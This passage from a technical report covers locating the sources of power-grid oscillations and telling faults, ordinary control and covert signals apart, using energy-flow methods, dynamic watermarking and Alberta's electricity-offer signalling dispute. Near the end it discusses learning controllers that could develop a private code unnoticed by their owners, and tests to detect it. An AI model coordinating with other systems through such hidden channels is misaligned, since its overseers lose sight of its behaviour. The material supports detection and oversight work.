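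The amplified swing is largest where the mode moves the grid most, which can be far from the source. This is how the 2005 valve failure in Alberta caused a swing ten times larger 1,100 miles away. NERC's *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021) lists three conditions for strong resonance: the source's frequency is close to the mode's, the mode has little damping, and the source is at a location that participates strongly in the mode. Two can be enough. The January 2019 oscillation spread across the eastern grid even though the mode was well damped.

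Maslennikov (2017) shows a simulated case in which one swing elsewhere on the grid was 275 per cent of the swing at the source. Wang and Maslennikov (2021) report in *IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* that the largest power swing was away from the source in 9 of the contest's 13 cases. They had searched more than 1,000 simulations for cases that would defeat location methods, so the proportion on a real grid may be lower.

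### Following the energy

The dissipating energy flow (DEF) method traces the direction in which an oscillation's energy travels. It needs a PMU at a bus, which is a point where lines, generators or loads connect. For each line leaving the bus, Maslennikov and colleagues calculate

W = ∫ (2π × ΔP × Δf dt + ΔQ × d(Δ ln V))

ΔP is the change in real power flowing from the bus into the line, and Δf is the change in frequency at the bus. ΔQ is the change in reactive power, which moves back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields, and Δ ln V is the change in the logarithm of the voltage. All four are measured from the steady state. During an oscillation, W rises or falls roughly linearly, and its slope is called the DE coefficient. A positive slope means energy flows from the bus into the line.

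The sign depends on how power and frequency move together. When frequency rises at a healthy generator, damping slightly reduces the generator's power output. The part of its power swing in step with frequency is therefore negative, and the generator absorbs energy from the oscillation. At the source, that part is positive.

Suppose three plants oscillate at 0.25 Hz and the voltages stay constant, so only the first term matters. The average product of two in-phase sinusoids is half the product of their amplitudes, so the slope is π times the amplitude of the in-phase power component times the amplitude of the frequency oscillation.

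| Plant | Whole power swing | Part in step with frequency | Frequency swing | DE coefficient (kW-radians per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 MW | +1.2 MW | 2.5 mHz | +9.42 |
| B | 18 MW | −0.16 MW | 7.5 mHz | −3.77 |
| C | 8 MW | −0.36 MW | 5.0 mHz | −5.65 |

Plants B and C together absorb what plant A supplies. Plant A is therefore the source, although plant B swings almost twice as much.

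In this example, less than 1 per cent of plant B's swing is in step with frequency, so a small timing error could make plant B look like a second source. An error of one degree between the power and frequency readings, which is 11 milliseconds at 0.25 Hz, would shift the in-step part by 0.31 megawatts. Plant A would still have the largest coefficient.

A real grid has no steady state to subtract, so Maslennikov and colleagues first isolate the oscillation. They choose a frequency from the spectrum, select the interval when the oscillation is strong, and apply a filter that keeps frequencies within 10 per cent of the chosen one. They then calculate the slope only from the middle of the interval, because the filter distorts the ends.

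These settings suit an oscillation from a faulty machine better than a coded message. In the phase-reversing code described earlier, power and frequency reverse together and their product keeps its sign, so the method should still work between reversals. But at 0.4 Hz the filter keeps only 0.04 Hz on either side, less than half the range over which that code spreads its energy. An analyst would need a wider filter, which would let in more noise. According to NERC, ISO New England's detection software covers 0.05 to 4 Hz, so it would not flag a code with one-minute symbols for tracing. For a code that slow, an analyst can use SCADA data to compare each plant's output directly with the grid frequency.

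### Naming a region from its tie-lines

An operator rarely has a PMU at every generator but can often measure the tie-lines, which connect its area to its neighbours. At a single frequency f, the DE coefficient of a line is

DE(f) = πf × Im(P̂θ̂* + Q̂v̂*)

P̂, θ̂, Q̂ and v̂ are complex numbers that give the size and phase of the oscillation in real power, voltage angle, reactive power and the logarithm of voltage. The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and Im denotes the imaginary part. This form gives the same average slope as the integral, and the analyst can calculate it from the Fourier transform of the record. Follum also derived a new expression for the energy flow under commonly observed conditions, and used simulated and measured data to validate three ways of estimating it.

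*A Passivity Interpretation of Energy-Based Forced Oscillation Source Location Methods* (Chevalier, Vorobev and Turitsyn, 2019) explains why the method works, using a frequency-domain form based on voltage and current. Kirchhoff's laws require all components' energy contributions to sum to zero. If lines and loads contribute nothing and every healthy generator absorbs energy, the source must supply all of that energy.

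The same balance holds for an area. Suppose an operator has two tie-lines, with 6 units of energy flowing in on one and 1 unit flowing out on the other. The area absorbs 5 units, so the source is outside it, in the direction of the line with the inflow. The operator needs no measurements from the neighbour, but must measure every tie-line for the sum to be complete. Even then, the operator could miss a second, weaker source inside the area, because the net flow would still be inward.

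ISO New England had an offline version of its tool during the Grand Gulf oscillation of June 2016. The energy flow on the lines to New York correctly showed that the source was outside New England, in New York's direction. The operator could tell from this which neighbour to call, but not that the plant was in Mississippi.

### The record of ISO New England's tool

Before deployment, the method passed all 23 cases in a library of simulated oscillations, 14 forced and 9 natural but poorly damped. It also passed more than 30 real cases from New England and two from the western grid. *Using Effective Generator Impedance for Forced Oscillation Source Location* (2017) reports more than 50 real events from the two grids. A particularly good test among these was a June 2016 event in which three units at a plant were running under the same conditions, each with its own PMU, and the method identified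 the one with the failed excitation system.

The automatic version has run since September 2017. According to NERC, it compares the pattern of energy flow with a stored template for each source that the available PMUs could identify. It then e-mails the control room a message naming the matching generator, plant or area. If it has identified a plant, it also e-mails the plant's staff.

In 2022 Maslennikov reported that the tool had found the correct generator and area in every case with a known source. This is the developer's own account, and it gives no count of those cases. If engineers confirmed a source mainly by checking the location the tool identified and finding a fault there, the cases it got wrong would be more likely to remain without a known source.

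Other operators have adopted the method. ISO New England's *ISO-NE continues to gain international recognition for innovative Oscillation Source Location Technology* says more than 26 organisations had asked for the software and more than 10 were implementing it, including India's grid operator. *Real time identification of power system oscillation sources using DEF method* (2026) describes a Python tool for Thailand.

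### The 2021 contest

A contest run by the engineering society IEEE and NASPI provides a comparison with other methods. *IEEE/NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* (Follum, Maslennikov and Farantatos, 2021) describes 13 cases simulated on a model of the western grid with 109 synchronous generators. The organisers left some sources without a PMU, dropped samples and added noise. Some cases had two sources, a varying frequency, or a source in a load or direct-current link. Teams had to name the area, the bus, the type of equipment and the type of controller.

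Sixty teams signed up and 21 submitted answers. Two teams tied for first place with 110 points, which the organisers describe as close to full marks. The median score was 55 and the lowest was 17. The organisers concluded that energy-based methods were the most effective and that implementation details could be critical. According to ISO New England, teams using its method took eight of the top nine places.

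The leading teams did more than apply the basic formula. According to NERC, General Electric's team, one of the two winners, fed energy-flow results into a pattern-recognition program. The other winner, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used a method based on the cross-spectra of the measurements, which the organisers also consider essentially energy-based.

The contest could have favoured the energy method, because Maslennikov helped to develop the method and design the contest, and the organisers checked the finished cases with ISO New England's own software. However, Wang and Maslennikov's search included cases that would defeat the energy method, as well as cases that would defeat a simple ranking by size. Two of the cases are relevant to messages because they used a varying frequency and a rectangular waveform, but none of the cases contained a code.

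### Loads, controls and missing sensors

The energy balance fails when an ordinary component supplies energy to the oscillation. *Using Passivity Theory to Interpret the Dissipating Energy Flow Method* (2018) describes an area of customer load near Boston that looked like a source because it sent energy out through a transformer in data from 17 oscillations between 0.195 and 0.576 Hz. Resistance in loads and lines can cause this. Maslennikov and colleagues therefore advise comparing the energy flow at generators only. This works if the source is a generator, but an analyst who suspects a large load, such as the heaters in the British trial, cannot leave loads out.

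A better formula of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. Chevalier and colleagues prove that in a standard model of a grid with resistive lines, no fixed quadratic formula can make every healthy component absorb energy or pass it on unchanged. They also offer a way to predict, without simulation, how well the method will perform on a particular grid. An operator could use it to find the places that the method is likely to misidentify as sources.

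Generator controls can also supply energy to an oscillation. Maslennikov warned in 2022 that strong controls at many inverters and direct-current links could make the source harder to locate. He called for synchronised instruments that take at least 200 readings a second, since inverter oscillations are often too fast for ordinary PMUs.

A missing sensor causes a different failure. In a simulation in *An Online Data-Driven Method to Locate Forced Oscillation Sources from Power Plants* (2022), every generator except the source had measurements. DEF found no generator sending out energy, so it identified no source. Two data-driven methods wrongly identified generators at other buses. DEF's empty result is arguably more useful in this case, because it gives the analyst a reason to check plants without a PMU.

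### When measurements cannot single out one source

Sun (2026), in *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems*, asks whether the measurements contain enough information for any method to succeed. The paper, from October 2026, assumes one steady sinusoid that enters the grid at one point on a list of candidates. A candidate can be a plant's power set-point, a voltage setting or a signal inside a controller. A model of the grid predicts what each candidate would produce at every sensor. For candidate k, this prediction is a list of complex numbers called gₖ, and the sensors record

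ŷ = α × gₖ

The analyst does not know the number α, which contains the source's size and phase, so only the proportions between sensors can identify a candidate. If one source would produce swings of 2 and 1 at two sensors, and another would produce 6 and 3, the second source at a third of its strength would produce the same swings as the first. A source that produces 2 and 3 has different proportions, so the analyst can distinguish it from the other two. Sun proves that the analyst can locate the source exactly if and only if every candidate produces some response and no two responses are multiples of each other.

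A single steady reading at one frequency can never distinguish two candidate sources, because any nonzero number is a multiple of any other. One sensor may still be enough if it also records how the oscillation began or captures several frequencies.

Real measurements have errors, so the difference between candidates has to be large enough. Sun measures it with a separation

δ = √(1 − μ²)

where μ is the similarity between the two lists of responses after scaling each to the same size. The separation is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for completely different ones. For the responses (2, 1) and (2, 3), it is about 0.50. If the total size of the measured response multiplied by δ is more than twice the largest possible error, the closest candidate is certain to be the true one. A source that produces 2 and 1 has a total response of √5, or 2.24, so the method would tolerate errors of up to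 about 0.55.

The method can fail when the sensors provide too little information. Sun simulated a small grid with four generators. With only the real power on one line, the method could not distinguish generator 1 from generator 3. A second sensor on another line raised their separation to 0.988. But adding a sensor does not always help. At 0.7 Hz, real power and current on the same line gave generators 3 and 4 a separation of only 0.00003. Sun then changed the load, line reactance or inertia by 1 per cent in six tests, and the method chose the wrong generator in two. With eight well-chosen readings, the minimum separation was 0.952 at 0.4 Hz, and the method was right in all eight test events.

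Sun repeated the work on models from the 2021 contest. With one current reading, the method could not distinguish two buses in the south of the grid in any of the 48 test windows. With 58 voltage and current readings from the region's boundary, it found the right bus every time. The contest's full set of 292 readings separated the buses further, but another 136 readings taken inside generators added little. An operator should therefore choose sensors for how differently they respond to each candidate source. PMUs placed to show a natural mode clearly may all record large swings, but in nearly the same proportions for every source.

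DEF reduces many readings to one score per bus, which can discard differences in the data. On the small grid, two simulated oscillations came from generator 2 and two from generator 4, but an automatic rule that selected the highest score identified generator 2 as the source of all four. When generator 4 was the source, every score was negative, so the rule selected the one closest to zero. Requiring a positive score would have avoided this error.

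In a larger test, Sun placed the source at the same generator but moved it between the governor, which controls turbine power, and the exciter, which controls voltage. Sun also tested complex DEF, an extension of DEF that keeps more of the measured information, and a measure of how closely voltage and reactive power move together.

| Method | Source in the governor | Source in the exciter |
|---|---|---|
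| DEF | 36 of 36 correct | 0 of 36 |
| Complex DEF | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Voltage and reactive power | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Comparison with the model | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The 36 windows in each column come from 12 simulations of one generator, so they do not give a general success rate. But they show that DEF can be wrong every time even though the measurements identify the source. If DEF and the voltage measure point to different plants, the analyst should keep both plants on the list.

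DEF can also fail when the source is outside the set of locations it can identify. In another contest model, sensors covered four lines in California. Comparison with the grid model correctly identified two sources in every window, but one was not at either end of a measured line, so a version of DEF limited to those ends could not identify it.

Comparison with a model performed best in these tests partly because the same simulator produced both the predictions and the events. In the largest test of the method, which covered governors at 48 buses, it found the right bus in all 21 events, but the smallest separation between buses was 0.033. Errors in a real grid's model could be large enough to affect the result when the separation is that small. The method also assumes that there is only one source, that it is on the list of candidates, and that its size and frequency stay constant. A coded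 signal breaks the last assumption. Each change of symbol produces a new transient, which might help to separate candidates, but Sun's theory does not cover that case.

### Power at frequencies beside the supply

Xu and Xu (2026) offer a different test in *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data*. It uses interharmonics, the components that an oscillation adds to the waveform on either side of the supply frequency. Something has to supply power at those frequencies, so a facility that sends out interharmonic power is a source.

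Earlier versions of the test needed waveform recordings. The September 2026 paper estimates the components from PMU data in four steps:

1. Find the oscillation's frequency from the spectrum of the phasor magnitude.
2. Assume that the waveform contains the supply frequency and one component on each side of it, such as 56.5 and 63.5 Hz for a 3.5 Hz oscillation on a 60 Hz grid.
3. Find the size and phase of all three components that best fit the PMU readings. This means solving for six unknowns, for which Xu and Xu recommend at least six readings covering one or two full cycles of the oscillation.
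4. Calculate the power of each interharmonic and compare its sign with that of the ordinary power. A generating plant is a source if the signs match, and a load is a source if they differ.

The test needs voltage and current measurements from the point where each suspect facility connects to the grid, but no grid model or tie-line data. It also treats loads and generators alike, which would help in a search for a signalling load.

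Xu and Xu applied the method to a wind farm oscillating at 3.5 Hz and a solar farm oscillating at 15 Hz. They calculated PMU readings from recorded waveforms, then compared estimates based on those readings with estimates made directly from the waveforms. The two agreed closely for the wind farm and less closely, though well enough to be usable, for the solar farm. The method identified both farms as sources, as did the utilities' own investigations. However, neither example includes a facility oscillating in response to a source elsewhere, so the results do not show how often the method would wrongly identify such a facility as the source.

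The estimates are very sensitive to where in its measurement window a PMU places the time stamp, and to any difference between the grid frequency and 60 Hz. Xu and Xu say that better algorithms can correct for the frequency difference, but they don't include those algorithms in the paper. They set the upper limit on oscillation frequency at 20 Hz, which is beyond the range of a PMU that reports 30 times a second.

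### What a location settles

A good result narrows the search from the whole grid to a region, a plant or sometimes one generator. The analyst can then ask the operator there for the set-point commands, controller software history, maintenance records and any entry in the register of authorised signals. The operator can also change the plant's output or control mode. If the oscillation stops with each change and returns when the change is reversed, this confirms the location without an energy formula.

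Measurements outside the plant may not show where in the plant the oscillation begins. Sun considers a controller with two stages, where a steady oscillation is added either before or after the first stage. The two cases can look identical from outside because the first stage's effect can't be distinguished from a difference in the oscillation's original size and phase, which are unknown. *Location Method for Forced Oscillation Sources Caused by Synchronous Generators* (2021) combines DEF with estimates of each generator's internal behaviour to identify the control loop responsible. The method worked on contest cases, but noise and weak oscillations limited it. A recording of the signal between the two stages would show directly where the oscillation was added, but only the plant's owner can supply one.

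Energy flow does not reveal a receiver either. A controller that only reads the grid frequency does not have to change its output, and its plant will absorb energy like any normally operating plant nearby.

Finding the exact source of an oscillation is not evidence that it was deliberate, because a sticking valve and a programmed message can produce the same oscillation at the same generator and send energy into the grid in the same way.

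## Judging whether a detected pattern is a message

To find out why a plant's output varies, an analyst has to compare explanations that fit the same measurements and find where their predictions differ.

Suppose an analyst has traced irregular steps in power to a gas-fired plant, plant A. For the past three weeks, its output has moved between two levels 3 megawatts apart, staying at each for one minute to several. A battery 200 kilometres away, plant B, could be a receiver because its controller reads the grid frequency.

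### Four rival explanations

| Explanation | What the measurements should show | What staff should find at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Variation that changes with wear, temperature or operating range | A defective part or a bad setting; repairing it ends the variation |
| Ordinary control | Variation that follows load, weather, frequency or a schedule by some rule | A control purpose that engineers can explain and reproduce in a simulator |
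| Authorised signal | A match with a registered time, place and waveform | An approval, and a person who can stop the signal on request |
| Unauthorised signal | Variation that the process doesn't need, perhaps with the structure of a code or a response elsewhere | A command, program or device that produces it without approval |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A sender could time the steps to coincide with real changes in load, and a worn valve can distort a message as easily as it distorts a control action. If engineers find a sticking valve at plant A, it accounts only for the variation it can physically produce, and the analyst still has to examine the rest.

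If the first three explanations fail, the pattern may still have a benign cause that nobody has thought of yet, so ruling them out does not show that it is an unauthorised signal. Dominion's engineers, for example, mistook the working cycle of data-centre computers for a stability problem.

### The register and the plant model

Checking the register of authorised signals takes minutes. A matching entry accounts for the variation it describes. The analyst should still subtract the registered waveform and test what is left, because someone could add a message to an approved test. A missing entry is much weaker evidence, because staff forget to register signals.

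Comparing the record with a plant model takes longer. The model predicts the plant's output from load, weather, grid frequency and set-points. If plant A spends equal time at its two levels, the steps have a variance of 2.25 megawatts squared. A model that leaves 0.15 megawatts squared unexplained accounts for 93 per cent of that variance. As with the baseline, the analyst should fit the model to data from before the steps began.

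A sender can work through the set-points, so even if they explain the pattern, it may still be a message. If the model explains 93 per cent of the variance with set-points among its inputs but only 10 per cent without them, the plant is following its set-points correctly, which makes a sticking valve unlikely. But the set-points themselves contain the steps, so the analyst has to find out who or what issued them.

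If load and weather explain the steps, ordinary control is the likely cause. A message is still possible, because a signal can follow the needs of the grid, as Bornholm's proposed frequency levels would have done.

### Signs of message structure

A receiver has to find where a message starts and tolerate noise. Many codes therefore use a few distinct levels, begin each message with the same sequence, and add redundant symbols that reveal or correct errors. An analyst can look for these features without decoding the message.

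Distinct levels are weak evidence of a message, since sticking valves, tap changers and on-off heaters all produce them. A repeated opening is stronger evidence. If each symbol is high or low at random, two bursts of steps have a 1 in 65,536 chance of beginning with the same 16 symbols. But twenty bursts make 190 pairs, and trying ten possible symbol lengths brings the total to 1,900 comparisons, enough to produce a match by chance about 3 per cent of the time. More bursts with the same opening would rule out chance, but they could still come from routine operation, such as a turbine that always runs the same start-up routine.

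Redundancy is harder to produce by accident. In a simple error check, the last symbol in each block of eight depends on whether the number of high symbols among some of the other seven is odd or even. Any one such rule would hold for 20 successive blocks in about one in a million random sequences. There are 256 such rules and eight places where the blocks could begin, so an analyst who tries them all has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of finding one that fits random data. A regular oscillation would also satisfy many of these rules, because every symbol in it is predictable. A match therefore matters only if the rest of the sequence is irregular.

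A message can also have none of this structure. Encryption makes the content look random, and a sender and receiver with accurate clocks may not need an opening.

### A response at another plant

The analyst can next check whether another system reacts to the pattern. Suppose plant B switches between charging and discharging about once an hour, and plant A produces 40 bursts of steps. If the two are unrelated, the chance of a switch in any given ten-second window is 1 in 360, so over all 40 bursts the analyst would expect a total of 0.11 switches between 90 and 100 seconds after a burst. Four would be surprising, even though the analyst might have picked any of the 360 windows in an hour, because the chance of finding four or more in at least one of them is about 0.2 per cent.

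Physical coupling is a more serious alternative explanation than chance. Plant B measures a frequency that plant A has just changed, so an ordinary control rule could make it respond after the same delay every time. The analyst should first subtract the expected droop response, then find times when an unrelated load changed the frequency by the same amount and at the same rate. If plant B reacts the same way to those changes, it is reacting to frequency. A reaction only to plant A's pattern is much harder to explain by coupling.

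A shared cause may also explain why plant B changes after plant A. For example, a dispatch centre might send an instruction that reaches plant A first and plant B 90 seconds later, and the centre's log would record this. Finding no response is only weak evidence that the pattern isn't a message, because a receiver can store what it reads or act on it days later.

### Logs, code and intervention

Inspecting the controller can provide the most direct evidence, but it requires the owner's consent or legal authority, whereas the tests so far use records that an operator may already hold. The analyst compares the running software with the manufacturer's version and checks who issued each command. Code that converts stored data into output levels and has no use in running the plant would be hard to explain as anything but signalling.

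Logs are weaker evidence when the sender has valid credentials or controls the equipment that writes the logs. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) gives an example of each. At Maroochy Shire in Australia, a former employee with the necessary credentials issued harmful commands to a sewage system. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack. An investigator should therefore compare the logs with readings from an instrument that the suspect controller cannot reach.

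Intervention is the riskiest test because it can interrupt production, disturb the grid and alert the sender. Staff should first copy the controller's memory, which a restart may erase, and then swap in a spare controller running standard software. If the steps continue, the cause is probably the valve or the incoming set-points. If they stop, the cause is the old controller or its settings. That would not prove the steps were deliberate, since steps caused by a programming error would also stop.

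Engineers can test the link to the receiver by changing the coupling. For example, a battery at plant A could absorb the 3-megawatt steps before they reach the grid. Suppose engineers run the battery in five of ten test periods, chosen at random, and plant B reacts in exactly the five periods without it. If the battery made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 252. The result would show that the reaction depends on a physical path from plant A, but not that anyone designed the steps for plant B to read.

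### Dynamic watermarking

All these tests assume that the measurements are genuine. Satchidanandan and Kumar propose checking this by deliberately disturbing the plant. They call a sensor malicious if it reports something other than what it measures. An honest actuator, meaning one that follows its control rule, adds a small random signal to its action and keeps the signal's values secret. If the sensor reports truthfully, the signal must appear in its readings in the form determined by the plant's physics.

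In their simplest case, the plant follows

x[t+1] = a × x[t] + b × u[t] + w[t+1]

Here x is the true value of the measured quantity, u is the actuator's input, w is random disturbance with variance σ_w², and a and b are known constants. The sensor reports z, which may differ from x. The actuator applies

u[t] = g[t] + e[t]

where g is the input that the control rule calculates from the reports and e is the private signal, or watermark, with variance σ_e². Everyone may know this variance, but only the actuator knows the values.

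Without the watermark, a malicious sensor could compute every input from the control rule and its own reports. It could then simulate a plant with its own random noise and report the simulated output, and the actuator could not detect the substitution. The watermark prevents this because the sensor sees e only in combination with w and cannot separate the two.

The actuator performs two tests over a long record:

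1. The average of (z[t+1] − a × z[t] − b × g[t] − b × e[t])² must equal σ_w².
2. The average of (z[t+1] − a × z[t] − b × g[t])² must equal b²σ_e² + σ_w².

The first test subtracts the watermark, which should leave only the plant's ordinary disturbance. The second leaves the watermark in, so its variance should appear as well. For example, let b = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ_e² = 0.25:

| Situation | Test 1 average | Test 2 average |
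|---|---|---|
| Required values | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Sensor reports an imaginary plant with normal noise | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Same, with noise raised to pass test 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Same, with noise lowered to pass test 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Truthful sensor, but another plant adds variation with variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

A sensor that ignores the watermark can adjust its noise to pass either test, but not both. With these numbers, distinguishing 1.25 from 1.00 in the first test requires about 500 readings for a 1 per cent false-alarm probability and a 90 per cent chance of detection. At one reading every four seconds, collecting them takes a little over half an hour.

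Satchidanandan and Kumar prove a much more general result. Let v be the distortion that a sensor's reports add to the disturbance the actuator calculates from them. If the reports pass both tests, the long-run average of v² is zero. Passing both tests means that v is uncorrelated with e. Because the sensor observes only the sum of e and w, v must then be uncorrelated with w too. Any lasting distortion would therefore raise the first average above σ_w². If the plant is stable, the average squared difference between the reported and true values is also zero.

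The proof assumes a linear plant with known constants a and b, Gaussian disturbances, an honest actuator and a secure network. A real plant meets these conditions only approximately, and an error in either constant could make an honest sensor fail the test. Satchidanandan and Kumar also note that the method does not distinguish a malicious component from a faulty one.

Even a perfect watermark test would not by itself detect a message. A controller that signals through its plant's output changes that output, and accurate sensors report the change. The last row of the table shows that another plant's message raises both averages equally. A sticking valve could do the same. If the sender runs the actuator that performs the test, it can subtract its own message before calculating either average.

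The theorem also limits only the long-run average of v². A sensor could alter 120 readings to send one short message and then report every later reading unaltered, and that average would still be zero. A test over a finite period might detect this, but only if the alterations were large enough.

Das, Dey and Chatterjee (2023), in *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems*, study a case closer to a signalling controller, where the sensors are honest but some actuators are malicious. They give conditions under which private signals from the honest actuators distinguish a compromised system from a normal one. The results rely on infinitely long records and do not show which components are malicious or how many there are. They note that attackers can potentially avoid detection indefinitely if every actuator is malicious.

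Watermarking is therefore best used to check the evidence, for instance to confirm that plant A's readings are not a replay. The operator should list the watermark's time, place and variance in the register but keep its values secret. If the watermark is not listed, an analyst at another company may find an unexplained random signal and start an investigation.

### Signals in Alberta's electricity offers

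The best-documented dispute over whether a pattern was a message comes from Alberta's wholesale electricity market. Firms there offer each generating unit's power in up to seven blocks, each priced between $0 and $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The system operator accepts the cheapest blocks first until supply meets demand. In 2013 the five largest firms controlled about 64 per cent of capacity.

About ten minutes after each hour, the operator published every offer, without the firms' names, in the Historical Trading Report. The consultancy CRA (2011) warned that this report and two others might let firms infer each other's offers in near real time, signal price increases and notice when a rival did not follow. In August 2013 the province's Market Surveillance Administrator alleged that large firms had used the Historical Trading Report to raise prices sharply. It described ten days between August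 2011 and April 2013 and said firms had "tagged" their offers with recognisable patterns.

*Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) documents the patterns, though the administrator did not. *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) explains that under TransCanada's pattern, prices on the first day of a month ended in .06 plus a multiple of nine cents, such as .15 or .24. The next day the series began at .07, and after seven days it returned to .06. At most 11 of the 100 possible endings fit the pattern on a given day, so five prices with random endings would all fit about once in 60,000 cases.

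Capital Power, another large firm, used a different pattern on 47 days in 2013. It offered at least four blocks at whole-dollar prices $1 apart, typically above $900. On 6 March, for the hour ending at 6 p.m., it priced 487 megawatt-hours at $974 to $980. The operator rarely accepted these blocks. The administrator thought Capital Power was using them to signal that it would keep this capacity expensive all day, so that rivals could raise their own prices without fear of being undercut.

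Two days later, Capital Power had a similar block of offers in place all day. TransCanada started with low prices and by early evening had moved 320 megawatts to between $835 and $950, just below Capital Power's level. The market price reached $850 that night. TransCanada made such changes on 85 per cent of the days when Capital Power used its pattern. But it also made them on other days when supply was tight, so scarcity could have prompted both firms to act as they did.

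The market's rules allowed a test based on delay. Offers for the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. appeared in the report at about 6.10, and firms could change their prices until two hours before delivery, so a rival could first use the information for the hour from 9 to 10 a.m. Brown and colleagues found that two large firms changed their offers with a delay consistent with using the report. One of them also seemed to respond differently to different rivals. This is stronger evidence than the delay because the report contained no names, so the firm would have needed some way to recognise whose offers it was reading.

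None of this showed what the patterns were for. People in the industry had suggested two innocent explanations to Brown and Eckert. Firms may have wanted to find their own offers quickly in the public data, or bored employees may have been amusing themselves. To test for coordination, Brown and Eckert asked whether each firm could have earned more by changing its own offers while its rivals' offers stayed the same. For each hour, they drew 1,000 possible levels of demand and compared the expected profit from the firm's actual offers with that from alternative offers.

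Both TransCanada and Capital Power could have earned more. Capital Power's potential gain was larger on days with the pattern, up to 18.5 per cent of its average hourly expected profit, and it could have achieved this just by lowering some prices. The cost of starting generators did not explain the difference. A firm that gives up this much may be relying on its rivals to respond. It may also have contracts that make high prices worthwhile, as Brown and Eckert mention when discussing an earlier British study. They conclude only that their results support the claim that the patterns helped firms coordinate, not that they prove it.

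The system operator called the alleged price-fixing "miniscule" in the long run, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS. An economist who analysed the market for the operator judged the firms' offers consistent with each firm maximising its own profit, but did not consider the patterns. Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas (2021) also studied firms acting alone. In *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, they used 52,584 hours of data to examine how publishing offer information affected those firms' market power.

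The evidence at the regulator's hearing also focused on firms acting alone. The administrator's report did not mention tagging. Most of the empirical work compared actual prices with those the firms' first offers would have produced. Brown and colleagues object that firms would have made different first offers if they had known they could not revise them.

The Alberta Utilities Commission ruled in May 2017 that the report had helped firms increase their market power in certain market conditions, and that firms could potentially use it for signalling. The evidence did not establish coordination in any specific instance. The commission ordered an end to publication, which stopped later that month. It could remove this possible means of signalling without deciding whether anyone had used it to send a message. A grid operator could likewise tighten the limits on a plant's variation without deciding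 whether the variation contained a message.

TransCanada's pattern ended in August 2013, the month the administrator published the allegations. An accusation would not affect a faulty valve, so the timing suggests that people controlled the pattern. The timing does not show their purpose, since a firm might also drop an innocent practice once it looked suspicious.

The case involved inferring intent from market data. The offers were exact numbers that firms had submitted and the operator had published, so there was no sensor noise or physical coupling to remove. Everyone agreed that the firms had chosen their prices but disagreed about why. An analyst of physical telemetry must first show that someone chose the variation, and has no obvious equivalent of lost profit unless the variation wastes fuel or wears out equipment.

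### Coordination that nobody intended

A third Alberta firm, ATCO, used no distinctive pattern but changed its offers on the days when Capital Power did. Brown and Eckert found that its behaviour was consistent with maximising its own profit, given what its rivals offered. ATCO could have been adapting to the market without sending a message or agreeing to anything.

Controllers on a grid could do the same. Suppose two batteries belong to different companies, and each controller adjusts its settings to earn more from stabilising the frequency. When one battery responds strongly, the frequency deviates less and the other has less to gain from responding. Over some weeks they may settle into taking turns. Their outputs would then show a consistent delay, and perhaps discrete levels and repeated sequences. Some of the tests described above would therefore point to a message, although neither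 company designed a signal.

An analyst can hold the second battery's behaviour fixed in a simulator and check whether the first would do better without the suspicious variation. If the variation helps the first battery even when the second doesn't react, it is probably ordinary control. If it costs money unless the second battery reacts, its purpose may be to influence the second. This test is more useful than interrupting the coupling between the batteries, because a message and mutual adaptation both depend on that coupling.

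This test can miss a message. A market or a grid can have several stable arrangements in which no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone. Two parties could use a message to choose one of these arrangements, and each would then appear to be acting purely in its own interest. Brown and colleagues make this point about the analysis that found Alberta's offers consistent with individual profit. The test can also suggest a message where there is none, since a poorly tuned controller can lose money without trying to influence anyone.

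Engineers can also separate the physical effect of a variation from its pattern. With permission, they inject power steps of the same size, speed and total energy as the first battery's, but in a different order. A controller that has only adapted to the grid should react to the steps according to their effect on frequency. If it reacts only to the original order, it is using the order itself as information. The comparison is harder to interpret for a controller with memory, which may react to order for ordinary reasons, such as how recently it last discharged.

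Engineers can also replace one battery's controller with a separately developed one that does the same job. If the pattern came from the two controllers adapting to each other, it should usually return after a period of adjustment, whereas an agreed code should stop working. For controllers that learn, engineers can repeat the training in a simulator from different starting points. If the same pattern appears every time, it probably results from how the grid works. If each pair of controllers develops its own arbitrary pattern that controllers from other pairs cannot use, the pattern works as a code.

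Such a code could arise without any engineer writing it or knowing about it. It would transfer information, but it would not be deliberate modulation by the engineers, because they did not choose it for that purpose. An investigator should therefore report separately whether one controller's variation carries information to another and whether any person intended it to. If the owners learn of the code and leave it running, the finding about intent may change even though the measurements stay the same.

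## Pooling data between operators

At 3.44 a.m. on 11 January 2019, the output of a steam turbine at a Florida power plant began to swing by about 200 megawatts every four seconds, and it kept swinging for 18 minutes. Power flows in New England, at the far end of the eastern North American grid, swung by about 50 megawatts. Instruments in every large control area recorded the oscillation, but nobody confirmed its source until several hours after it stopped.

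### What the coordinators saw in 2019

The cause was the failed voltage connection described earlier, which made the turbine's controls repeatedly close and reopen the steam valves. According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), the controls acted when the generator's electrical output and the steam power going in seemed to differ by more than 20 per cent. The false reading created such a mismatch, which disappeared each time the valves closed and came back when they reopened. The plant's control system accepted a power reading if two of its three transducers matched, but all three took their voltage from the failed connection and so gave the same wrong reading.

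Some reliability coordinators, which each oversee the security of one large area of the grid, detected the oscillation with software that analysed PMU data. Others noticed it in their SCADA data or learned of it through reports from power plants whose generators were swinging in response. Operators took several of these generators off automatic generation control, the system that adjusts output to balance supply and demand, in case that was the cause or the machines were at risk. As the event subsided, some were considering shutting down larger units for safety, although the fault was in Florida.

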